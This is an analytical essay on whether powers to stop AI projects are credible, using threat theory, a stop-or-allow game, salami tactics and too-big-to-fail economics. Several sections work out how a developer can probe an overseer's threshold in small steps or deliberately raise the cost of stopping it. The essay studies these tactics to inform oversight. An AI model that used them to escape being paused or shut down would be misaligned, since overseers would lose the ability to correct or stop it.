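# Whether powers to stop AI projects are credible when stopping is costly to the overseer

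## What a stop power is and what makes a threat credible

A stop power is the authority and practical ability to pause the deployment of an AI system, revoke the licence of the company that runs it, or halt the training of a new model. The overseer is whoever holds this power, which may be a company's own leadership or board, a regulator, or a government. The developer is the company or team whose project the overseer can stop. Overseers seldom use these powers, but developers change their behaviour because they might. A company that expects a regulator to withdraw an unsafe product has a reason to fix it first. That reason disappears if the company expects the regulator to back down. Overseers often have reasons to back down, because stopping a project can make them lose revenue, public services, tax income or a lead over a rival. A threat is credible when the developer believes that the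 overseer will carry it out if the developer does not comply. The theory of when that belief is reasonable comes from economics and military strategy, and much of it dates from the 1950s and 1960s.

### Three kinds of stop

Pausing a deployment means withdrawing a finished model from some or all of its users while keeping the option of restoring it. The developer's own leadership can do this at any time, and some public authorities can require it. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to restrict access to models and fine their providers up to 3 percent of global turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A government may also use a power created for another purpose, as the United States did in June 2026 when it applied export controls to two Anthropic models. The developer loses sales during the pause and perhaps some customers for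 good. Customers, who may include government agencies, lose a tool. A government that orders a pause therefore bears some of the harm itself, because governments depend on the companies they regulate for their own operations and in some cases for investments and taxes (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026, *Who Can Say No?*).

A licence permits an activity that would otherwise be unlawful, so a developer whose licence is revoked must stop that activity until it obtains another. Banks and nuclear operators need licences to operate, but AI developers mostly do not. As the law professor Oren Perez points out in *The Law of Stop* (2026), the US executive order of June 2026 on frontier AI disclaims any licensing requirement. The nearest equivalent in China is an order to suspend a service, which regulators can issue when a company refuses to correct a violation. Private companies also grant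 licences, and a California statute requires the provider of a generative model to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has disabled the model's disclosure labels. In that case the overseer is a company that loses a paying customer by revoking the licence. A public regulator does not lose income this way, but it answers to politicians and the public when users lose their service, and it may have to defend its decision in court.

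A training run is the computation that produces a new model, often taking weeks or months on thousands of chips. In practice, the company doing the training holds the power to halt it. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found binding stop provisions in seven; all seven apply to systems in use, services or market access, and none to training runs. A company may divide the power internally. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the leadership's decisions. Companies sometimes halt training. OpenAI halted parts of its own for two weeks in 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

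The public hardly notices when a training run is halted, because no customer has used the model yet. The company bears the loss, in idle chips and lost time. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that a company that pauses alone risks falling years behind its rivals and dropping out of the leading group, without making anyone safer. When the company's own leadership orders the halt, the overseer and the developer are nearly the same party, so they bear nearly the same loss. A government that halts a domestic training run risks its country's lead over others, if it believes there is one.

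### Ability, authority and willingness

People who discuss "kill switches" tend to conflate the means to stop a system, the right to order the stop, and the willingness to give the order.

An overseer needs the technical ability to stop a project. OpenAI's *Control Room*, a system the company described in November 2026, halts the output of its research models within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. This ability can also shrink. Running a powerful model at scale still takes specialised chips, typically in central clusters, which gives governments a place to intervene, but *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warns that a true peer-to-peer network might leave no obvious one.

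Legal authority is the right to order a stop. The European Commission has some of this authority. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a July 2026 bill that would give some to the US Department of Homeland Security.

Willingness is whether an overseer who has both the means and the right to stop a project gives the order when it is needed. The 35 seconds at OpenAI run from the decision to the halt, so they don't measure how long the decision takes or whether anyone makes it.

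Perez gives an example from outside AI of people who could have stopped something and did not. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts transit station, and the steps caught his shirt. The riders who passed him could have pressed a marked stop button beside them without anyone's permission, but more than twenty minutes went by before a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later. Those riders would have lost almost nothing by pressing the button, while an overseer may lose a great deal by stopping an AI project.

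It is hard to tell from the record how often AI systems go unstopped because nobody was willing to stop them. Perez had two language models code 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in about 80 percent of them. In 632 incidents a stop was possible but absent, which the coding attributed to missing authority in 506 cases and missing technology in 126. A separate category covered stops that somebody had available but did not use. If an operator could have shut down its own system but had no legal duty to do so, a coder could blame either the operator's unwillingness or everyone else's lack of authority to make it act. Perez accepts that either choice is reasonable, and the two models disagreed on 273 of the 972 incidents without a stop. The count of 506 also depends on a rule that classified harms from AI-generated content, such as deepfakes, as cases of missing legal authority. The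 figures are therefore good evidence that stops are rare, but weaker evidence about why.

Published company policies also do not settle whether a threat to stop is credible. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults one policy for promising to pause development "when necessary" without specifying what would trigger the pause. The pause then depends entirely on whether whoever is in charge at the time is willing to order it. Rosenbacke and colleagues account for this in their definition of control, which requires a person who can stop the system and has something to lose by not stopping it.

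An overseer can credibly threaten to stop a project only if it has the ability and authority to do so. If it has both, the threat's credibility depends on the overseer's willingness to act, which the developer has to guess.

### Threats, warnings and promises

The standard definitions of threats and warnings come from the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). A party makes a threat when it says it will respond to another party's action in a way that it would clearly prefer not to once the action has been taken. If it would want to respond that way anyway, Schelling prefers the word "warning". A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, and one who says he will shoot is making a threat.

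When a regulator says "Fix this or we withdraw the model", it may be giving a warning or making a threat. It is a warning if leaving the unfixed model up would be worse for the regulator than taking it down. The regulator then only has to communicate the facts, which may be difficult. It is a threat if the regulator would rather do nothing about an unfixed model. The developer then has a reason to doubt that the regulator will act, and clear communication won't remove it.

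A promise is a commitment that the other party welcomes or, in Schelling's more cautious definition, one that the other party can enforce or release as it chooses. Threats often need an accompanying promise. A developer that expects a shutdown whether or not it complies gains nothing by complying, so an overseer that threatens to stop a project must also assure the developer that compliance will keep it running. The developer's incentive to comply is the difference between the chance of a stop if it doesn't comply and the chance if it does. An overseer that would stop a non-compliant project 70 percent of the time and a compliant one 60 percent of the time seems strict, but it gives the developer an incentive of only ten percentage points.

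When a promise works, the other side has done its part and the promise must be kept, whereas a threat that works need not be carried out because the other side complies. Large threats can look attractive for this reason. But if a threat fails, the threatener must either carry it out at a loss to itself or reveal that it did not mean it. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, remarks that no threat is too large for deterrence unless it is so large that nobody believes it. For example, threatening prison for overtime parking would do no harm if it stopped all overtime parking, but drivers might well find the threat too awful to believe.

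In the later book he adds that threats also fail by accident, when the threatener misjudges what the other side wants or the message doesn't get through. Anyone who threatens something ruinous, assuming they will never have to do it, is gambling that the other side will understand the threat.

Schelling argues that a threat can be credible even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target. He rejects the common view, roughly shared by the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, that a threat is plausible only if it would hurt the target more. Suppose someone threatens to blow his brains out over your new suit unless you give him the last slice of toast. He would suffer more than you, but if you know he has made sure he must go through with it, you hand over the toast. Credibility depends on how the threatener's own options compare when he has to decide. A government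 that would lose more from a shutdown than the developer would can therefore make a credible threat, if it believes it would lose even more by letting the breach pass. If it would lose nothing by letting the breach pass, its threat is not credible, even when a shutdown would do it little harm.

### Reasoning from the last move

Game theorists test a threat by working backward from the last move. Suppose a father is driving his daughter to the beach, and she is kicking the back of his seat. He says he will turn the car round if she kicks again. She chooses whether to kick or sit still, and then he chooses whether to drive on or go home. He would most like a quiet drive to the beach, but he has looked forward to the trip all week and would rather put up with the kicking than go home. She would most like to kick and still get to the beach, but she would rather sit still and get there than go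 home.

Backward induction means solving the last decision first and then working back. The father decides last. Once his daughter has kicked, he can either go to the beach with a sore back or not go at all, and he drives on. The daughter can work this out beforehand, so she kicks.

Another pair of plans looks stable. She sits still, and the father plans to turn round if she kicks. Given his plan, sitting still is the best she can do. Given that she sits still, he loses nothing by his plan, since he never has to act on it. Neither would gain by changing plans alone, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium, the basic notion of a stable outcome in game theory. But if she did kick, he would not want to turn round. To rule out such cases, the economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter requirement in 1965, called subgame perfection. A subgame is whatever remains of the game from a given decision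 point on. Plans are subgame perfect if each player's plan is best for that player, given the other's, from every decision point onward, including points that play never reaches. The father's plan is not best for him from the point just after a kick, so this pair of plans is not subgame perfect.

The result depends on his preferences. If the kicking made driving dangerous, he would prefer to go home, so his words would be a warning and she would be wise to sit still. The argument also assumes that she knows his preferences, that both of them reason correctly, and that they will take no later car journeys on which she might remember what he did on this one.

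*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies the same test to two countries that agree to hold back AI development, each threatening to restart if the other cheats. An overseer would threaten to stop development rather than restart it, but the same logic applies. After a breach, the threat is credible, and can hold the agreement together, only if the remaining strategic stake exceeds the extra cost of development plus the extra risk of catastrophe to everything else the country values.

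### Time inconsistency, deterrence and the central puzzle

The father's plan is what economists call time-inconsistent: it is best to announce in advance but no longer best to carry out when the moment comes. To prevent kicking, he announces at breakfast that it means going home. Once the kick has happened on the motorway, going home can't prevent it and has only downsides. So he could have meant what he said at breakfast and still not want to go home after the kick.

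*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) formalizes credibility for a regulator that governs how far a developer may advance a technology. A rule is time-consistent if, after every possible history of decisions, including those the rule was meant to prevent, the regulator has no clearly better way to continue, with past payments treated as sunk. The paper notes that a regulator may lose its incentive to enforce a limit as the technology advances. A developer who foresees this can plan around it.

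Deterrence is an attempt to influence another party's choices by influencing how it expects you to respond. Schelling argues that it requires a mixture of conflict and common interest, because it is impossible between parties who share no interests, not even in avoiding mutual disaster, and unnecessary between parties who fully agree. He thought that deterring a friend differs only in degree from deterring an enemy. Overseers and developers are mostly closer to friends, since both usually want the project to succeed but disagree about how much risk or delay to accept. Schelling compares such cases to a parent disciplining a child, where the punishment may hurt the parent as much as the child or more.

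That common interest creates the central puzzle, which is that a threat severe enough to make a developer obey may be hard to believe. A stop frightens a developer because it destroys something valuable, and the overseer often has a share in the same thing. A board that halts its company's main training run gives up the company's own position. A government that withdraws a widely used model takes it away from its own agencies and voters. Milder measures, such as a small fine, are easy to believe because they do the overseer little harm, but a rich developer can pay and carry on. More severe measures raise the stopping cost, meaning what the overseer itself loses by using the power, and so make the developer more suspicious that the overseer will back down. A developer who is confident enough of this will call the threat, meaning go ahead in the expectation that nothing will happen.

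If the danger is grave enough and stopping the project would remove it, an overseer may prefer to stop it even if it would lose a lot by doing so. In that case its threat is credible, and a sensible developer will heed it. Credibility therefore depends on how much harm the stop would prevent and how much the overseer would lose by ordering it.

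## When stopping is worth its cost to the overseer

A simple game assigns values to the harm that a stop would prevent and to what the overseer would lose by ordering it. The game omits much that matters in practice, but it shows how dangerous a project must be before a threat to stop it becomes credible, and how much a developer can do below that level without being stopped.

### The stop-or-allow game

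The developer moves first. It either meets the overseer's safety conditions or skips them, which is faster or cheaper. The overseer sees what the developer did, estimates the probability p that the project will cause serious harm, and either stops the project or allows it. If the harm happens, the overseer loses H.

The game closely resembles one in Daniel Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), a lecture on coercion he gave in 1959. In Ellsberg's game, the target of a threat complies or resists, and the threatener accepts or punishes. For an overseer, the cost of punishing is the stopping cost c.

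An overseer that allows the project expects to lose p × H. Stopping it seldom removes the whole danger, since a rival may build the same thing or users may keep copies. The effectiveness e is the share of the expected harm that a stop prevents. An overseer that stops the project therefore loses c for certain and still expects to lose the remaining (1 − e) × p × H. Stopping is the better choice when

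c + (1 − e)pH < pH,

which simplifies to epH > c. Dividing both sides by eH gives the threshold probability:

p* = c / (eH).

The overseer stops the project if it thinks the harm is more likely than p*, and otherwise allows it.

Weather forecasters have used almost the same rule for decades. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI forecasting model, traces it to work from 1952 and 1977: take precautions whenever the probability of bad weather exceeds the cost of the precaution divided by the loss from going without it. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) applies the rule to protecting roads from ice. Both papers assume that the precaution prevents the entire loss. *Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models* (2015) covers precautions that only reduce the loss. Its rule is that the client acts when the odds exceed C/(L + C − M), where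 C is the cost of acting, L is the loss without protection, and M is the total loss if the client acts and the bad event happens. For the overseer, M is c + (1 − e)H, so the threshold is again c/(eH).

What the road authority pays for salt doesn't affect whether ice forms. A developer, however, can estimate the overseer's stopping cost and adjust its behavior accordingly, so a high c also makes the danger more likely.

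### A worked example

Suppose that H is 1,000 and c is 60, both in, say, millions of dollars, and that e is 0.8. The threshold is then 60 / (0.8 × 1,000), or 7.5 percent. The probability of harm is 1 percent if the developer complies and 5 percent if it proceeds unsafely.

| Developer | Overseer | Overseer's expected loss | Developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | Allows | 10 | 0 |
| Proceeds | Allows | 50 | +30 |
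| Proceeds | Stops | 70 | −70 |

Once the developer has proceeded, the overseer loses 70 if it stops the project, with 60 coming from the stop itself and 10 from the fifth of the expected harm that the stop doesn't prevent. It loses only 50 if it allows the project, so it does better by allowing it. The developer foresees this and proceeds. The overseer would have lost only 10 if the developer had complied.

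If the developer believed the threat, the overseer would be 40 better off and would never have to carry it out. But if the developer proceeds anyway, carrying out the threat leaves the overseer 20 worse off than backing down would, so the developer doesn't believe it. An overseer in this position would gain by binding itself in advance.

At 5 percent, a stop prevents an expected harm of 40, so the threat to stop would be credible if stopping cost the overseer less than 40. It would also be credible at the current cost of 60 if the harm were worse than 1,500. Making the stop more effective wouldn't be enough by itself, because even a stop that removed the whole danger would prevent an expected harm of only 50, which is less than the cost.

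The threat also fails if the stopping cost, c, is below 8. Stopping a compliant project prevents an expected harm of 8, so the overseer would stop the project whether or not the developer complied, and the developer would have no reason to comply. In this example the threat works only if c is between 8 and 40. A higher stopping cost makes the threat less credible, but it also gives the developer more reason to believe that the overseer will let a compliant project continue.

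### The developer's loss and the overseer's loss

A developer is seldom certain what the overseer will do. If it puts the chance of a stop at q, its expected payoff from proceeding is 30(1 − q) − 70q, or 30 − 100q. The payoff from complying is zero, so the developer complies only if q is above 30 percent.

A harsher stop lowers that figure. If the developer stood to lose 270 instead of 70, a chance of just over 10 percent would be enough. *Trust or Check?* (2026) finds a similar effect in a model where developers and users interact repeatedly and safe systems cost more to build. Stronger punishment makes safe development worthwhile in the long run, while weak enforcement lets unsafe developers persist or take over.

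Raising the developer's loss doesn't change the overseer's choice, though. The overseer still loses 70 by stopping and 50 by allowing, so a developer that knows these numbers puts the chance of a stop at zero, however much a stop would hurt it. The developer's loss affects deterrence only if the developer believes the threat, which depends on the overseer's losses.

A legislature that tries to strengthen a regulator by giving it a more drastic power may therefore weaken the threat. Suppose the regulator could previously withdraw one product but can now only shut down the whole company, and this raises the developer's loss to 270 and the regulator's own cost to 150. The threshold rises from 7.5 to 18.75 percent, so the developer loses more from a stop but can go further before it has to expect one.

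The developer may not know c either. Suppose it thinks c is equally likely to be anything from 20 to 100. The overseer would stop a project with a 5 percent risk only if c were below 40, so the developer puts the chance of a stop at 25 percent and proceeds. If it instead thinks the range is 20 to 80, it puts the chance at one in three and complies, although c is actually 60 in both cases. An overseer therefore gains by seeming to have little to lose from stopping, so a developer has reason to discount what the overseer says about c and look instead at what it has done in the past.

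Some formal models of AI regulation assume that the regulator would act. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies how a safety standard changes the way AI companies divide safety work among themselves. Its model assumes that any company that falls short of the standard faces strict penalties. This is reasonable for the paper's question, but it takes for granted that the overseer's threat is credible.

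In other models, regulators have payoffs of their own. In *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025), they bear separate costs for regulating and punishing, earn a reward for catching unsafe developers, and benefit when people adopt AI. *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) uses an evolutionary game, in which strategies with higher payoffs spread. As the cost of regulating rises from 2 to 14 units, regulators shift towards inaction, and larger direct benefits from regulating shift them back. That cost is for supervision, so the result supports the direction of the effect but gives little indication of how large it would be when the regulator has to stop a project.

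### Violations in small steps

A developer that knows the overseer's threshold also knows how much risk it can impose before the overseer stops the project. In the example, the developer could raise the risk to 7 percent and the overseer would still allow the project, because the overseer would lose 70 by allowing it and 74 by stopping it. At 10 percent, the overseer would stop the project, because it would lose 100 by allowing it and only 80 by stopping it.

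A developer that knew all this could go straight to 7 percent. Small steps are useful to a developer that doesn't know where the threshold is, or that faces an overseer who judges each step separately. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling compares the tactic to a child whose parents have told him to stay out of the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades a little, and before long the parents are asking him only to stay within sight. People also test a commitment by going slightly past the limit, ready to call it an accident if anyone objects. A developer might deliver a safety report late, or release a model to somewhat more users than agreed, to see how the overseer responds.

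Suppose the risk starts at 1 percent and each step adds two percentage points. Undoing the latest step would prevent an expected harm of 16, and a stop costs 60, so an overseer that considers only the latest step will never stop the project. After four steps the risk is 9 percent, and an overseer that considered the whole project would stop it, because the expected loss is 90 if the project continues and 78 if it is stopped.

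Whether stopping is worthwhile also depends on what the overseer expects the developer to do next. *Salami Tactics* (2021) models a state that takes influence from a rival bit by bit, with the American annexation of Florida and Russia's interventions in Georgia and Ukraine as cases. The rival gives way when it would lose more by retaliating than the present and future influence it expects to save. In the running example, the overseer loses 66 if it stops a project at 3 percent. If it allows the project, it loses 30 if the developer goes no further, but 70 if the developer continues to 7 percent, where the overseer would no longer find a stop worthwhile. An overseer that foresees the later steps should therefore stop the project at 3 percent. This gives the developer a reason to present every step as the last, as does the state in *Salami Tactics*, because small steps work best when the rival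 doesn't fear more of them. They also work better when they are easy to take and hard to reverse, when retaliation is costly, and when there is more to gain afterwards.

It is less clear that the steps will keep coming. Gieczewski (2023), in *Noisy Screening and Brinkmanship*, studies a relationship in which one side makes a demand each period and the other accepts it or quits for good. The demanding side doesn't know how much the other will tolerate. In an earlier version of this model, Jean Tirole found that the demanding side does best to choose one demand and repeat it. Anyone who would refuse that demand quits at the start, and asking for slightly more is no more worthwhile later than it was in the first period.

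Gieczewski adds small, temporary changes, hidden from the side making demands, in how much the other side loses by accepting. A slightly larger demand then ends the relationship only if the other side is already near its limit and accepting happens to hurt it more than usual. That risk is tiny compared with the gain, so the demands gradually increase. If the other side considers only the present, they increase until it quits. If a developer makes the demands and an overseer can only accept them or end the project, the overseer's growing leniency would be poor evidence that the developer is safe from a stop. The developer could keep taking small steps until it caused a stop that hurt both of them. Quitting is permanent in the model, which fits a revoked licence better than a temporary pause.

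An overseer could try to prevent probing by stating its exact threshold, but that tells the developer how close it can get without being stopped. Schelling suggests that a party unable to define its commitments in detail may benefit from a reputation for sometimes reacting when it doesn't need to. An overseer with that reputation gives a developer a reason to stay well below the threshold.

### Disagreement about the danger

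The p and H in the formula are the overseer's own estimates, and the developer may think they are wrong. The overseer will stop the unsafe project if it believes the risk is 8 percent instead of 5. It will also stop the project if it believes the harm would be 2,000, because its threshold then falls to 3.75 percent. If it believes the harm would be 500, the threshold rises to 15 percent. To predict what the overseer will do, a developer has to guess these estimates, whatever its own view of the danger. Ellsberg concluded that logic can't settle how to make a threat succeed, because payoffs and risks are subjective estimates.

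Honest disagreement about the risk can cause a stop that neither side wanted. If a developer sincerely estimates the risk at 2 percent and assumes the overseer agrees, it will think the threat to stop the project is a bluff. But an overseer that estimates the risk at 8 percent intends to carry out the threat. The developer usually knows more about its own system, so the overseer has reason to listen to it, but the developer also has an interest in a low estimate. If the overseer would stop the project at 8 percent but not at 7, persuading it that the risk is 7 percent saves the project without making it any safer.

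The size of H matters just as much. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, reported in 2026 that California's SB 53 sets its line at 50 deaths or more than a billion dollars in damage, and requires companies only to report on their precautions, not to halt deployment. If H is one billion dollars and e is 0.8, an overseer that would lose more than 800 million dollars by stopping has a threshold above 100 percent, so it would allow the project even if it were certain of the harm. A company deciding whether to withdraw its main product could easily be in this position if it considered only the financial damage.

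Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, found that when probabilities are unclear, many people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates. An overseer whose best estimate of harm is 5 percent might then act as if it were 8 percent and stop the project. But the consequences of stopping may be just as unclear, and the overseer could be cautious about those too. Ambiguity makes the threat to stop more credible only if the overseer finds the project's potential harm harder to judge than the consequences of stopping.

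One fixed threshold for every project avoids some of these arguments but will fit some projects badly. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) standard for approving drugs accepts a 2.5 percent chance of approving one that doesn't work. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) weighs the harm of wrongly approving a drug against the harm of wrongly rejecting it. The best threshold was 27.9 percent for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no existing therapy in the analysis, but below 2.5 percent for prostate cancer. These are error rates in clinical trials, not probabilities of a disaster, but a single trigger for all AI systems would have the same weakness because H and c differ between systems.

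### When the overseer bears only part of the harm or the cost

So far the overseer has borne all of the harm and all of the cost of stopping. Suppose instead that the harm of 1,000 and the cost of 60 are losses to society, and that the overseer bears a share a of the harm and a share b of the cost. It then stops when e × p × aH exceeds bc, so its threshold for p is b/a times society's threshold of c/(eH).

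An overseer that bears half the harm and the whole cost of stopping stops a project only if the risk exceeds 15 percent. It therefore allows a project with a 10 percent risk, although stopping it would leave society 20 better off. An overseer that bears the whole harm and half the cost stops a project if the risk exceeds 3.75 percent. It therefore stops a project with a 5 percent risk, although society's expected loss is 70 with the stop and 50 without it.

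Company leaders often bear too little of the harm from releasing a system early. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models two companies that each decide when to release a system. The first to release gets most of the market, while much of the harm from an early release falls on other people. In Qi's main numerical example, the companies release at time 0.38, but the best time for society would be 2.64. A tax equal to the harm makes the companies bear all of it, but it delays the release only to 0.78, because each company still fears that the other will take the market. If the main cost of waiting is the business lost to a rival, making a company pay for the harm solves only part of the problem.

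FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an opinion piece from a free-market organisation, argues that the FDA is too slow to approve drugs. When the agency approves a bad drug, newspapers write about the victims and blame it, but when it fails to approve a good one, no one connects the resulting deaths to its decision.

An AI regulator that is too strict before a system is released could still be too lenient once it is in use. Leaver (2009), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, models officials who want to serve the public but also want to avoid criticism, so they make decisions that keep interest groups quiet and their own mistakes hidden. Data from US state utility commissions fit this explanation and not the view that industry had captured the commissions. Before a drug or an AI model is released, few people know that they are missing it. But if a regulator stops a model with millions of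 users, they will complain the same day, and a regulator that had approved the model would be admitting a mistake.

One remedy is to change what overseers gain and lose. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, proposes paying bank examiners partly in "phantom" securities whose value follows the bank's debt and shares. These would be mostly debt, so examiners would lose money if they failed to intervene and the bank got into trouble. This would be harder for AI, because an AI system can injure outsiders without much damage to its developer's finances, unless courts make the developer pay.

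An overseer that bears too little of the stopping cost can sometimes be useful, because its readiness to stop too often makes the developer comply. The overseer with a threshold of 3.75 percent can credibly threaten to stop a project with a 5 percent risk. The developer therefore complies, the risk stays at 1 percent, and society loses 10 instead of 50 without any stop taking place. But if the overseer bore less than about 13 percent of the stopping cost, its cost would fall below 8 and it would stop the compliant project as well.

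### What the model leaves out

The overseer in the game sees for free whether the developer has complied, but real overseers need money and staff to find out. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes the simplest inspection game, in which an inspector pays to check on someone who is tempted to break the rules. Inspecting would be a waste if nobody broke the rules, but people would break them if nobody inspected, so in the only stable outcome both inspections and violations happen some of the time. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) shows that an inspector does better if it can announce an inspection rate and commit to it. Even an overseer with a low stopping cost should therefore expect some unsafe projects if it has to pay to see them.

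The game also leaves out the overseer's anger. *Credible Threats* (2025) builds a theory in which anger and frustration make people willing to punish at a loss to themselves. In the running example, stopping leaves the overseer 20 worse off than allowing, so punishing the developer would have to be worth more than 20 to it. An overseer that had expected compliance might well be that angry. This seems more likely with a president or a company founder who decides alone than with an agency that takes months to decide, since anger may fade in that time.

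Most overseers also have more options than stopping a project or allowing it. They can ask for a particular repair, restrict some uses of a system, or negotiate over conditions. They also usually deal with the same developer again. The game holds c and e fixed, but in practice a project tends to become more costly to stop as more people depend on it. Stopping it may also prevent less of the harm once rivals can do the same thing.

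## Why stopping becomes more expensive

A model that a few thousand people try out in January may be scheduling hospital operations by December. The overseer has the same legal power in both months but would lose far more by using it in December.

### What the overseer loses

The most visible loss is the interruption of services. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an organisation may find it hard to switch off a system because it has no workable alternative. They offer no data, but their argument suggests that the number of users is a poor guide to how much disruption a shutdown would cause. Withdrawing a chatbot with 100 million casual users might be less disruptive than withdrawing a program that dispatches a country's ambulances.

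A stop also reduces growth and investment. The developer loses revenue, its suppliers lose orders, and its lenders may not get their money back. The cost of a stop includes the income that the data centres would still have earned, but not the money already spent on them, which is gone whether or not the overseer acts. Part of the loss can come before any stop, since investors who expect one may sell.

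A government that stops a project also loses the systems its own agencies use. It bears all of that loss but only some of what private customers lose. If it bears a tenth of private losses, losing a tool worth 10 to its agencies matters as much to it as an interruption in which private customers lose 100. A developer might therefore gain more protection from a stop by selling cheaply to the ministry that oversees it than by doubling its private sales.

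The overseer may also lose a lead over rivals, though a regulator with a narrow safety mandate may care little about this unless the politicians above it do.

If these losses together double the stopping cost from 60 to 120, the threshold rises from 7.5 to 15 percent. If rivals also replace most of the stopped work, a stop might prevent only 30 percent of the expected harm instead of 80 percent. The threshold would then be 20 percent at a cost of 60 and 40 percent at a cost of 120.

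| Stopping cost | Threshold if a stop prevents 80% of the harm | Threshold if it prevents 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 7.5% | 20% |
| 120 | 15% | 40% |

With a threshold of 40 percent, a developer could impose a 39 percent risk and still expect the overseer to allow the project. The overseer would lose 390 by allowing it and 393 by stopping it, so allowing it wouldn't be timid or careless.

### What rivals do after a stop

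Rivals can raise the threshold by overtaking the stopped project, which adds to c, and by doing the same dangerous work themselves, which lowers e. Easy switching between suppliers has a mixed effect because it lowers c but can also lower e. If customers can move to another company's model within a day, the stop causes little disruption. But if that model is just as dangerous, the harm continues there.

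*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies racing from a system that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Without a common rule to slow them, they take 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. A rule that slowed all three would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1 percent. If one company adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way, depending on what they stand to win, so the industry gets only part of the benefit. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario and are not estimates.

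An overseer with authority over a whole industry may therefore find a broad stop more worthwhile than a narrow one. If stopping one company costs 60 and prevents 30 percent of the harm, the threshold is 20 percent. If stopping every company costs 120 and prevents 80 percent of the harm, the threshold falls to 15 percent.

### Becoming too important to stop

Economists have studied a similar problem in companies that lose money. János Kornai observed that state-owned firms in socialist economies could overspend year after year because the state covered their losses. He called this a soft budget constraint. Managers expected a rescue, so they had little reason to cut costs.

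In 1995 the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin explained why even a lender that cares only about money might keep rescuing a bad project. Suppose a bank lends 100 to a project without knowing that it is bad. The project then needs another 100 to finish, after which the bank will recover 120. The bank will lose 80 in total, so it would not have lent had it known. But the first 100 is already gone, and a second loan of 100 brings in 120, so the bank lends again. Entrepreneurs with bad projects foresee this and apply for loans. If the bank could commit to refusing the second loan, they would stay away.

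An overseer that approves an AI project at an early stage can end up in the bank's position. The overseer can't yet tell whether the project is safe, and by the time it can, hospitals and companies may rely on the system so heavily that stopping it would be worse for the overseer than letting it continue. A developer with a dangerous project can foresee this, and so has a reason to start it.

A developer can also raise the stopping cost on purpose. Suppose the cost is only 30 and the other numbers are as before. The overseer would lose 50 by allowing a project with a 5 percent risk and 40 by stopping it, so its threat is credible and the developer complies. Now suppose the developer spends 12 on free access for schools, which raises the stopping cost to 45. The overseer would now lose 55 by stopping the project and still only 50 by allowing it, so it allows the project, and the developer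 is 18 better off than if it had complied. The overseer would find it hard to object to the free access, because the schools benefit and a developer that had never thought about oversight might make the same offer to win customers.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, applies "too big to fail" to AI. Governments cannot credibly promise to let a critical industry collapse or to leave disaster victims without help. Companies that expect such help take less care, an effect known as charity hazard. For this to happen with AI, a disaster would have to be large enough to trigger an emergency response, and the government would have to see the industry as critical to the economy or national security. Trout considers the first condition met until more of the catastrophes experts warn about can be ruled out, and thinks the second is becoming more likely.

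A government might help without bailing the company out, by sending emergency teams, compensating victims, or giving the company cheap loans and contracts. It is unclear how much of this help companies can count on. Trout briefly examined the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill and found that such help was quite limited. Governments could charge companies for the protection in advance, but they struggle to set the price. The US terrorism insurance programme, for instance, charges essentially flat rates, and only after a loss.

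Refusing to rescue a company is a different decision from stopping it, though the same dependence makes both difficult. A promise of no bailouts could make a stop less credible. If a government stops a company and then protects its customers and creditors, the stop does less damage. A government that has ruled out such help may be more reluctant to order the stop.

### Investment and bailout promises in 2026

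In August 2026 Jeff Schmid, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, asked whether AI was becoming another sector too big to fail. He warned that when spending is this large and concentrated, one sector's troubles can become a problem for the whole economy (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Fed official is asking whether AI is becoming 'too big to fail'*). Large technology companies had nearly $2.4 trillion in AI spending commitments. Chipmakers, cloud providers and model developers had also invested in one another, so trouble at one company could spread to the rest. The Kansas City Fed's *Beyond Valuations* describes investment that involves many industries, financial institutions and markets, with risks beyond a sudden fall in prices.

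These figures roughly indicate what a collapse of the whole industry would cost. They are weaker evidence about the cost of a typical stop, since withdrawing one model for a month need not bankrupt anyone. But the links between companies make it hard to predict how far the damage would spread, and an overseer that dislikes uncertainty may hesitate for that reason alone.

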